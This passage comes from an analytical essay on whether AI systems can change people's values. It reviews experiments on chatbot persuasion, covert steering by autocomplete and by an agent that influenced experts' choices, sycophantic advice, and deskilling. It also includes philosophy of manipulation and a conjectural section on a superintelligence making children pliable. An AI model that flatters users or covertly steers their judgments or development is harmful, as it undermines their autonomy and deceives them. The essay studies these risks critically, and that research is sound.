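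They used the second formula for all the unrelated rounds, whatever the first rating was. Suppose that nobody is persuaded, but an 8 drifts down to 7 and a 2 drifts up to 3. The persuasion rounds score 0.125 and 0.5, an average of about 0.31. The unrelated rounds score −0.125 and 0.5, an average of about 0.19. On the index, the chatbot would have an advantage of 0.125 although it had persuaded nobody. Teng and colleagues found an advantage of 0.128 after two weeks. The numbers in the example are invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but drift alone could produce a difference of that size.

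Teng and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean by splitting the unrelated rounds into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Right after the chat, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, whereas the ratings the chatbot had tried to shift had. This is good evidence that regression did not cause the immediate effect.

Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings from the unrelated rounds fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets was also closing. If both started at 7.5, and one fell to 7.0 after five minutes with the chatbot while the other fell to 6.9 over two weeks without it, the chatbot would have had no lasting effect. Testing for a lasting effect requires comparing the whole change, from the first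 rating to the last, with the change in unrelated rounds that started equally high or low. Teng and colleagues don't report that comparison, so their claim is unproven.

The immediate effect is better supported, but it may not be due entirely to the chatbot's persuasion. The comparison chats were about subjects like pets, and thinking about a case for five minutes might lead people to moderate an extreme rating even without being steered. A chatbot that discussed the same cases neutrally would have been a better comparison.

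Even a lasting change in these ratings would be a change in how people judge particular cases. Someone who becomes more forgiving of the manager may care about fairness as much as before but give more weight to the pressure the manager was under. People also weren't very sure of these judgments. Before the experiment, 42 other people rated possible cases, and their average confidence in their ratings of the eight chosen cases ranged from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9.

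The ratings of deserved punishment also changed little and inconsistently. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was instructed to target only immorality and that people judge punishment separately. This explains the result well if the chatbot changed people's verdicts about immorality. If it had changed one of their values, that would probably have affected their answers to questions it wasn't targeting, such as those about punishment.

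Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may outlast that of people, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days. But their own experiment had no human persuader, and the two experiments used different tasks.

### Neutral help that tilted priorities

Rahman and colleagues came closer to testing values because they used Schwartz's questionnaire. Chatting with a neutral "thinking partner" shifted people's priorities towards personal values, but the difference had disappeared by the next task.

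Most of the shift came from self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the group that read a fixed text. Concern for others fell in relative priority, but people's raw ratings of it hardly fell. The conversations seem to have made ambition more prominent without making people much more callous.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect a shared bias, since earlier studies found that commercial models favour the priorities of rich Western societies, which put more weight on personal achievement. Their experiment can't confirm this. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra thinking time may have caused some of the shift.

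If the models caused the shift, they did so without recommending anything. An adviser asked about a job offer in another city has to decide how much to say about the salary and how much about the partner who would rather stay, and can cover both while still emphasizing one. People who rated the chatbot more highly did not shift significantly more, so a high rating was not a warning sign either.

The effect disappeared partly because people who had read the fixed text also drifted towards personal values, which accounted for about a third of the narrowing between the groups. Those who had talked to a chatbot moved only part of the way back to where they had started. Since both groups ended up in a similar place, the remaining shift probably came from the dilemmas or from answering the questionnaire repeatedly.

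### Borrowed words

Choosing words for people can influence them in a way that choosing considerations doesn't, because they come to think of the words as their own. Psychologists have found that people who tailor a message to an audience later remember and judge its subject in line with what they wrote. People also infer their attitudes from their behaviour, as Strandberg's participants seem to have done when they defended answers they had never given.

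In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI suggesting how to continue their sentences. When the AI favoured one side, people wrote more in favour of that side and afterwards reported opinions closer to it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with larger experiments on several social issues. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that biased suggestions again shifted people's attitudes. Most participants didn't notice the influence. The suggestions also had more effect when they appeared during writing than when people read them as fixed text, so the arguments alone can't explain all of the shift.

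Warning people that the AI was biased did not protect them from its influence. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback to strengthen grant proposals and believes that keeping her mind active will stop the AI from affecting her thinking. The failed warnings are a reason to doubt this, though the people in those experiments were writing about public issues rather than their own fields.

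These experiments measured attitudes to single issues, so they don't show that anyone's values changed. Rahman and colleagues tested more directly whether borrowing a model's words affects people's values. They compared each person's written advice with the messages that person had received from the model and with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words and ideas with the person's own conversation, even though the software prevented pasting. People rarely copied more than a word or two in a row. However, the amount they borrowed did not explain how far their value priorities shifted.

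A single conversation may be too short for borrowed words to matter. Someone who drafts letters, speeches and apologies with the same assistant for ten years will have described what they care about many times in the assistant's words. No experiment has followed people for long enough to show whether they start to believe those descriptions.

### Handing over the judgment

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment on experts, who might seem well placed to keep control of their own reasoning. The experiment examined decisions that have more than one reasonable answer, where the choice depends on the expert's experience and values. The full paper is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

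The researchers recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs analyses, to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to decide whether the cooperative should expand the programme or end it.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), analysts made four choices before the final recommendation. They picked a measure of productivity, a method of comparison, and which farms to include, and they decided whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice and for the recommendation, a secret coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

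On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the agent had made no difference. Analysts who had already chosen an option often switched when the agent favoured the other one.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation raised support for the option it favoured by only 17 points, which could be chance. But the leans assigned by coin flips were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. An AI may therefore not need to argue for a conclusion if it can influence the choices that lead to it. The prediction analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the team also registered its plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

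Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, although the agent had supplied considerations, words and most of the judgments. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The analysts' choices don't show that the agent changed what they valued. Whether to count each farm equally or favour large producers depends partly on whose interests matter, but an analyst could follow the agent's suggestion without coming to care more about large farms. The cooperative was fictional, both options were defensible, and going along saved time. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. The distinction would matter little to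 the cooperative's farmers, because if a system settled such questions for thousands of analysts, they would carry out its priorities either way.

### What people ask Claude to decide

The best evidence from outside the laboratory on how often people hand over such judgments comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They rated the risk of distortion to a user's value judgments as moderate if the user regularly asked Claude to settle questions of right and wrong, such as whether the user was a good person. They rated it as severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgment, for example by telling Claude that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

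| What the conversation could distort | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| View of reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

(The last column also counts conversations with moderate potential.)

These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations daily. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations about relationships, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user cared about.

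Sharma and colleagues found that no value judgments had been distorted, but they looked for signs such as regret within a single conversation, which would miss anyone who had adopted Claude's view. The ratings were also rough. Another version of Claude assigned them on a four-level scale, and although over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, the two could still have disagreed often about what was moderate and what was severe.

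Anthropic notes in its summary that these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal and emotional decisions. So users often hand over the judgment themselves, which is not always bad. Sharma and colleagues accept that a patient can reasonably defer to a doctor, but object when deferring leads people to judgments that don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely shows what those values were.

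Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear, because the models, users' trust in them, or the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI can also end deliberation early by agreeing. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality through flattering agreement. Falsely precise claims and invented information were less common. Users often sought this agreement and built on it, so their claims grew more extreme as the conversation went on.

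In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such sycophancy in personal advice. They found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

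Strengthening a judgment the user already favours is a poor way for an AI to install new values. Someone who decides not to apologise to a friend may still value friendship highly but believe the friend was at fault. Over years, though, advice that confirms the user's judgments could weaken the habit of considering other people's side, on which concern for others partly depends. Cheng's experiments were too short to test this.

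People's approval does little to correct the problem, as the thumbs-up ratings for Claude's more distorting conversations suggested. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential to distort. Bad advice can be popular even when it isn't flattering. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the version of Sabour's experiment published in a journal in September. Among people seeking advice on emotional problems, 86.5 per cent called one of the two manipulative advisers helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral one.

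### Why one effect seemed to last and the other vanished

Teng and colleagues found an effect after two weeks, while Rahman and colleagues found none after one more task. These results appear to conflict. Regression to the mean may explain part of the difference, and so may the measures each team used. Teng's participants rated the same eight cases each time, so they could remember deciding that the manager wasn't so bad. Rahman's participants faced a new dilemma and then described themselves with new questions, so they had no earlier verdict to recall. If memory explains the difference, a conversation can have a lasting effect on how someone judges a case while its effect on their value priorities fades within minutes.

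Teng's chatbot was also instructed to push in a chosen direction, while Rahman's was not. Deliberate attempts to change values can have effects that last longer than the one Rahman found. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sharon Arieli and colleagues, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect on their values four weeks later. But the policy opinions that Hackenburg's AI changed had mostly reverted within months.

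Changing a person's verdicts on individual cases might also change their values. If an assistant persuaded someone to excuse favouritism by a manager, then a judge, then a football coach, that person might eventually conclude that fairness doesn't matter much to them. A superintelligence that advised a person on every decision would have thousands of chances to do this. So far this is conjecture, because nobody has shown that changing a person's verdict on one case changes their verdicts even on similar cases.

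A longer experiment could reconcile the results by measuring verdicts and values in the same people. Three groups would discuss cases where someone favours a friend or relative over others. An AI would push for leniency towards favouritism in the first group and for strictness in the second, with people assigned between these two at random, regardless of their initial ratings. The third group would discuss the cases with a neutral thinking partner, and a fourth would talk about something else. Half of each group would have one conversation, and the other half would have one a week for six months.

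Because the direction would be assigned at random, regression to the mean would affect the lenient and strict groups equally. Everyone would also rate the cases twice before the first conversation, so the researchers could measure how much ratings drift on their own. On the day of the last conversation, and again two weeks and six months later, participants would rate the original cases and new ones, answer Schwartz's questionnaire, and divide real money between a friend and a stranger. Reliably detecting an effect size of 0.2 would require about 400 people in each of the eight subgroups, or about 3,200 in total, which is close to the number of voters in the chatbot trial by Velez and colleagues.

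If the only lasting change was in ratings of the original cases, the AI would have changed only people's opinions about those cases. If questionnaire answers shifted on the first day and then went back, it would have altered the priorities active at that moment, as Rahman and colleagues believe. To show that reasoning with an AI had changed people's values, the lenient and strict groups would have to differ six months later on new cases, on the questionnaire and in how they divided the money. If that happened only after weekly conversations, it would mean that repeated reasoning with an AI can change values when a single conversation can't.

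## Changing the kind of minds people have

An AI could weaken the abilities people use to form their values without changing the values themselves. The resident might care about the forest as much as ever but no longer be able to get through a 60-page wildlife survey, hold an opinion the neighbours reject, or sit through a meeting with the developer. Most of the evidence that values resist change comes from adults, whose habits of thought had already formed, so it is much weaker evidence about children. If an AI changed how children learn to think, those children might pass the change on to their own.

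### Values and capacities

A capacity is something a person can do, whatever they value. Sustained attention is the capacity to stay with one long or dull task. Independent judgment is the capacity to reach a conclusion by one's own reasoning and keep it until someone offers a good reason to change it. Tolerance of disagreement is the capacity to keep dealing with people whose views one dislikes.

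Changing a person's values moves them in a particular direction, such as towards wealth and away from nature, but weakening a mental capacity such as concentration does not. Someone who can't concentrate might come to care more about nature or more about wealth, depending on which messages reach them, but they will be worse at examining those messages.

Schwartz's questionnaire can measure how much people value thinking for themselves, but researchers need a test to find out whether they do it. A person could value independence and still copy an AI's answer every time.

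Childhood matters here because people develop many of their capacities and values early. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. This is slow. If adulthood starts at 18 and lasts about 60 years in a stable population, a change that affected every child born from now on would reach

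share of adults = (years from now − 18) / 60

A superintelligent system could change a population's values by influencing what kind of minds children are born with. Suppose it did this for every child born after a certain date. If the birth rate were steady and everyone lived to 78, none of the adults would have such minds for the first 18 years, half would after 48 years, and all would after 78 years. The plan would take decades, but the system wouldn't have to persuade any adults to change their values.

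### What reading does to the brain

Schools have already changed most people's brains by teaching them to read. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school.

In good readers, written words strongly activated a patch of the left visual cortex, and written sentences also activated areas that process speech. The same patch responded slightly less to faces in literate people than in illiterate people of similar social standing, which suggests that words had taken over part of it. But literacy strengthened other responses to images and speech. Most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

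The groups differed in more than literacy, since some lived in cities and others in the countryside. To avoid this problem, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons in either letters or spoken language (*Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, 2024). After two weeks, the two groups' visual responses had changed differently, but mainly because the response to words fell in the spoken-language group. Stronger responses to words also did not come with weaker responses to faces or objects.

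These studies show that a cultural invention can reorganise the brain, even in adulthood, but not that it changes anyone's judgment or values. A literate person can read a scientific paper or a racist pamphlet, and brain scans can't predict which they will believe.

### Did the medieval Church make Europeans individualists?

A better-known argument concerns family life. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), propose the following chain of events:

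1. Before Christianity, most Europeans lived in clans or other tight networks of relatives, which rewarded loyalty and obedience.
2. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriage between cousins, eventually as distant as sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, adoption and arranged marriage.
3. The clans broke up, leaving small households that had to deal with strangers.
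4. Children who grew up in those households became more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of outsiders.

The researchers compiled 24 psychological measures, from surveys and laboratory games to the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Countries with a longer history under the Western Church tended to have a more individualistic and outward-looking psychology (a correlation of 0.63). An extra 500 years under the Church was associated with differences of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on four of the measures, including trust in outsiders and the importance of tradition. *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (McDermott-Murphy, 2019) reports that it was also associated with 91 per cent less cousin marriage.

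Because countries differ in many ways, Schulz and colleagues also compared regions within European countries and the adult children of immigrants living in the same country. The children whose parents came from places with a longer history under the Western Church were more individualistic on average. This suggests that a way of thinking can outlast the institution that produced it, though parents could also have passed on other features of their home countries.

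Critics doubt the Church's role. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, point out that related societies resemble each other anyway. In their replication, a century under the Western Church was associated with a drop of 0.23 standard deviations in the strength of kinship ties. When they used a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry, the drop shrank to 0.06. They also suggest that the Church's rules may have reflected changes already under way.

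Three historians, in an article published by the American Historical Association (2020), object that no medieval Church had the power to impose such rules and that there is little evidence ordinary people obeyed them. Cousin marriage was also common in Europe between 1750 and 1850.

In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, Henrich (2022) replies that Passmore and Watts criticized the weakest evidence, the comparison of countries, and ignored the evidence from regions and immigrants. He also notes that German dialects, except for Yiddish, which Jews spoke, replaced their old words for in-laws with terms that echo Church law. But in the same exchange, the sociologist Fenggang Yang notes that one of the regional correlations would disappear if Turkey were excluded.

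Family institutions plausibly shape how people think, but the size of the Church's contribution is uncertain. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that causation is hard to establish without a decisive natural experiment. Most of their measures also concern values or behaviour rather than capacities. The closest to a capacity is an analytical thinking task, which asks, for example, whether a rabbit belongs with a dog (both are animals) or a carrot (rabbits eat carrots). The task covered only 31 countries, and the link between its results and the researchers' kinship index could be due to chance.

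If the argument is right, it supports the side-effect view, since the clergy who banned cousin marriage weren't trying to make people more individualistic. The change also took centuries.

### Skill and critical thinking under heavy use of AI

The evidence on AI covers periods of minutes or months. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of what people can still do when the AI is taken away.

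| People and task | Use of AI | Result without AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics | Unrestricted GPT-4 | Exam performance 17% lower than that of students who never had it | One school system and subject |
| 1,222 people solving short arithmetic and reading problems | About ten minutes of help | Solved fewer problems and gave up more often | Tested as soon as the help ended |
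| 52 software developers learning a new programming library | Chat assistant | Scored about 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those without AI | Small sample, tested the same day |
| 133 patent lawyers | Drafting assistant for three months | Gains mainly among senior lawyers, none on average among juniors | One profession |
| Doctors performing colonoscopies | Routine use of an AI that spots growths | Found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% | No random assignment |

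The students' practice grades had risen by 48 per cent while they had the AI, so those grades would have misled any teacher who relied on them. Most of these people failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had. Riva and colleagues cite a recent medical education article that calls this "never-skilling". For children, it is a greater danger than losing skills, because they still have most of their skills to learn.

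The finding about giving up is the most relevant to capacities, because persistence is part of sustained attention. But people may have given up because they were annoyed at losing a helpful tool. Some gains from using AI also remain without it. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant kept part of their improvement when the system went down.

Evidence on critical thinking is weaker because it relies mostly on surveys. In one survey of 666 people, those who used AI more had lower critical-thinking scores, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. In another, of 319 office workers, those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) reports that about a quarter of students felt their critical thinking had declined, but many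 others felt it had improved, especially after about three years of use. Those students were also three years older by then, which could explain some of the improvement. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) concludes that the question is still open and that results depend on how people use AI.

There is even less evidence on memory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation lost spatial memory faster over three years. It also cites a 2025 analysis that linked digital technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither examined chatbots, which can compose people's thoughts for them as well as store facts.

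### Converging words and ideas

People also form their values by comparing different ways of living and thinking, so a narrower range of ideas could limit them even if each person reasoned as well as before. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, but those stories were also more alike. In another experiment, rewarding originality made AI-assisted writing more varied, though still less varied than unassisted writing.

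The convergence may favour some cultures over others. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) cites a study in which Indian writers who used AI suggestions moved towards a Western style. Speech may be changing too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed recordings of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from AI-edited scripts, and people can use the same words without sharing the same values.

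The story experiments each covered a single task, so they don't show whether people's own ideas stay more alike after they stop using the AI. If the similarity comes only from the AI's suggestions, it should disappear when the suggestions stop.

### Children with AI companions

Children learn to tolerate disagreement partly by quarrelling with friends and making up. An AI companion that never sulks, gets bored or wants its turn gives them little practice at this. In 2025 the American charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. Nearly a third found talking to one at least as satisfying as talking to real friends.

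These figures show that the habit is widespread, but they don't measure its effects. The survey was based on teenagers' own reports, collected only once, and it defined companions broadly. Lonely teenagers may seek out companions, companions may make teenagers lonelier, or shy teenagers may use them to rehearse conversations they later have with people. Distinguishing between these explanations would take a trial that followed children for years.

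Talking to a machine can help young children learn. In 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a smart speaker, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding, whether an adult or the speaker asked them. But this was one session with a scripted reader, which is quite different from years with a companion designed to please.

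### How a superintelligence might shape a generation

Everything in this section is conjecture. A superintelligence trying to make people more pliable could influence how children grow up by becoming the companion they confide in and the adviser their parents consult. If it settled every quarrel and relieved every moment of boredom, children might never learn to do either for themselves. It could teach them mathematics very well but give them ready-made answers to questions about right and wrong. Parents would then see exam results rise but not notice their children's independent judgment weakening.

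Brain-connected devices are a more distant possibility. Experimental implants already let some paralysed people control a cursor with their brain signals, and electrical stimulation can alter a patient's desires. If healthy people one day wore devices that regulated their attention, whoever controlled the devices could alter their attention directly. An adult might recover by switching the device off, but a child who had grown up with one might never have learned to regulate their attention without it.

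The same outcome could arise without a plan, as a form of gradual disempowerment, if companies sold AI tutors and companions that children enjoy. In either case, the system would have to reach nearly all children, despite large differences in how families, schools and countries raise them.

### Losing a capacity and no longer wanting it

Weakened capacities could cause lock-in, a change that a society can't or won't reverse. People who have never concentrated for three hours don't know what they are missing, and parents and teachers can't easily pass on a skill they lack. Noticing the loss also takes some of the independent judgment that has weakened. If the resident's grandchildren found long arguments unbearable, they might regard public inquiries as a strange old custom and vote to abolish them.

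A mathematical model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Riva and colleagues cite, describes a related problem in which accurate AI advice leaves people collectively knowing less. The advice gives each person less reason to learn, but people's learning also adds to a shared stock of general knowledge on which everyone's decisions depend. Under some conditions that stock runs down, even though each person's choice is sensible. Nobody has observed this happening to a society.

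Literacy gives us reason to hope that people could regain a lost capacity. Many illiterate adults want to read because they see what reading does for others, and Dehaene's participants show that adults can still learn. Lock-in would therefore be most likely if the capacity disappeared almost everywhere, or if AI made it seem useless. A few schools, countries or religious communities that kept the old skills could provide teachers and let others see what those skills do for people.

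The philosopher John Gray makes a more radical objection in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (2026), arguing that technologies have always altered human beings themselves and that human autonomy is a modern myth. But even if nobody has ever judged fully independently, some people accept bad arguments more readily than others, and a population could come to accept them more readily than it does now.

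### Could AI tutoring strengthen minds instead?

Some of the best-designed studies support the opposite prediction. Riva and colleagues describe a trial with 194 physics students in which an AI tutor built on sound teaching principles produced larger gains than an active classroom lesson, in less time. In another experiment, undergraduates who had used ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without AI, and the gains were still there a week later. The gains were larger for students who had asked the AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them. In the high-school experiment, a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm.

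AI might also help people who disagree. In an experiment with 1,500 participants making economic decisions, even a rather flattering model brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and it made their decisions more accurate when there was a right answer.

A superhumanly patient tutor could give every child the attention that only rich families can now afford. It could ask for the child's view before offering its own, and present the best case for the other side. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) compares AI to the calculator, which can build a skill or replace it depending on how teachers use it. Riva and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people think before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced their overreliance on it, but they liked the system less. Companies competing for users would have a reason to remove that step. These trials measured knowledge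 and single decisions, so they don't show that AI tutoring strengthens a general capacity.

Cohort data, which compare people born in different years, could show which prediction is right. Researchers would test 16-year-olds every year without AI. The pupils would read a long, unfamiliar text, judge a claim that a confident adviser had got wrong, and explain an opponent's position well enough for the opponent to accept it. Scores might fall for other reasons, such as phones or a pandemic, so the researchers would compare districts where schools adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late:

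effect of AI = change between cohorts in early districts − change in late districts

If the average score fell from 100 to 94 in the early districts and from 100 to 98 in the late ones, the estimated effect would be −4 points. Ideally, a lottery would decide which districts went first and whether their tutors gave hints or answers.

If AI strengthens capacities, pupils' test scores without AI should rise with each extra year of use and stay up after several months without it. If AI replaces them, scores with AI should rise while scores without it fall, most of all among pupils who started youngest. To look for lock-in, the researchers could offer everyone free lessons in whatever they did badly. It would be a warning sign if, with each new cohort, the pupils who most needed the lessons became less likely to want them.

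## Value change and consent

Parents shape their children's minds without asking them, and friends, teachers and good arguments keep changing people's values for the rest of their lives. If an AI does the same, it isn't obvious what makes the change wrong. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann considers this question by comparing two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a friend takes him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more concerts, and eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love the music.

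Daniel and Elsa end up with the same harmless taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Ammann calls such changes legitimate or illegitimate. The terms come from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns procedures rather than results. Ammann judges legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on any evening. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to change course.

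A third case is less clear. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm keeps offering videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley was not drugged and could have closed the app. But Finley never set out to explore jazz, the algorithm was meant to earn a company revenue, and such platforms can be hard to stop using. Ammann considers the change only partly legitimate. Social media feeds, companion apps and flattering assistants resemble Finley's case much more than Elsa's, so self-determination alone does not settle many of the important cases.

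In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann adds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes either. An assistant that kept Daniel away from jazz because he had once found it boring would also wrong him.

### What counts as manipulation

The cult seems to have manipulated Elsa, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains as influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Unlike someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint, a person under hidden influence does not fully understand their own decision. In one of their examples, your friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink that evening. By this definition,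 your friends have manipulated you even if you agree that you shouldn't drink.

This account fits an assistant that quietly leaves the forest out of every answer, but some manipulation happens openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has never planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, yet she starts to doubt her decision.

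Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that the advertisements merely gave Zaire bad reasons, and that she still made up her own mind. Klenk's further objection is harder to answer. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices it, so whether a salesman has manipulated a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Governments might then conclude that they should educate the public rather than restrain manipulators.

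Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do, which is to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of an ideal, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. An open guilt trip counts as manipulation if the guilt is excessive. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred because the ideals are the manipulator's own. On this account, a preacher who sincerely believes doubters will go to hell does not manipulate a congregation by terrifying it.

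Noggle's account is hard to apply to values. People can agree that a false belief about the forest is faulty, but they disagree about whether caring more about housing than about owls is a fault. To condemn an AI on these grounds, they would first have to decide which values are mistaken, a decision that judging the process was supposed to avoid. Nagging and peer pressure are also hard to fit into the account, because the victim may see everything accurately and still give in. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to treat giving in against one's better judgment as another kind of mistake.

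On Klenk's own account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose a method without regard to whether it shows the person any reasons to do so. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) applies this to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which serve to keep people watching. A recommender can count as manipulative even if neither the system nor its designers intended any harm, because its function explains its choices and showing people reasons plays no part in them. This account best fits the side-effect view, on which nobody intends the change.

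Klenk's account is also broad. He accepts that parents manipulate young children who can't yet follow the reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. Indifference to reasons may therefore identify manipulation without showing that it is wrong. The account describes only the manipulator's conduct, and doesn't explain when a changed value still belongs to the person who holds it.

### Approval before, approval after, and history

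Theories of autonomy, or self-government, are attempts to explain this. Suppose the resident lies awake worrying about the forest and asks an assistant for help. The assistant learns that the resident sleeps better when they care less about the forest. For a year it turns every mention of the forest into a joke, usually late at night when the resident is too tired to think clearly, and warmly encourages their other interests. The resident now cares little about nature, sleeps well and is grateful.

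If the standard is approval beforehand, the assistant did wrong, because the resident agreed to worry less but would have refused to care less. But this standard also rules out changes that most people would welcome. A man who despises his immigrant neighbours might refuse any offer to make him like them, and then come to like them after they look after him during an illness. The standard can also allow too much, since Elsa may have agreed to join the cult without knowing what it would do to her.

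If the standard is approval afterwards, the assistant did nothing wrong, because the resident is grateful. The main theory behind this standard comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes but wish they didn't. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is truly a person's own if they identify with it, and he accepted that it doesn't matter how they came to do so.

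Alfred Mele objected in 1995 with a story about two academics. Ann works tirelessly because of values she developed over many years. Beth is easygoing until her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her values like Ann's overnight. Beth now endorses her hard work as fully as Ann does, but it is hard to believe that the new values are hers in the same way.

Mele and John Christman therefore take a person's history into account. Mele thinks the brainwashers wronged Beth by bypassing her ability to control her own mental life. In 1991 Christman asked whether people would have resisted the process that gave them a desire if they had paid attention to that process. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2020) adds that a person's endorsement doesn't count if it arose under conditions that effectively prevented them from reflecting.

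| Change of values | Approval beforehand | Approval afterwards | Judgment free to work throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes the resident care less about nature | No | Yes | No |
| The man comes to like his neighbours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel learns to love jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The brainwashers make Beth hard-working | No | Yes | No |

Only the history standard distinguishes the assistant from the kind neighbours, which is a good reason to prefer it. But it is hard to apply to childhood, because small children have little judgment for anyone to bypass. A reasonable answer is that good parents raise children who can later question what they learned. An AI that settled every moral question for a child would fail this test even if it taught admirable values.

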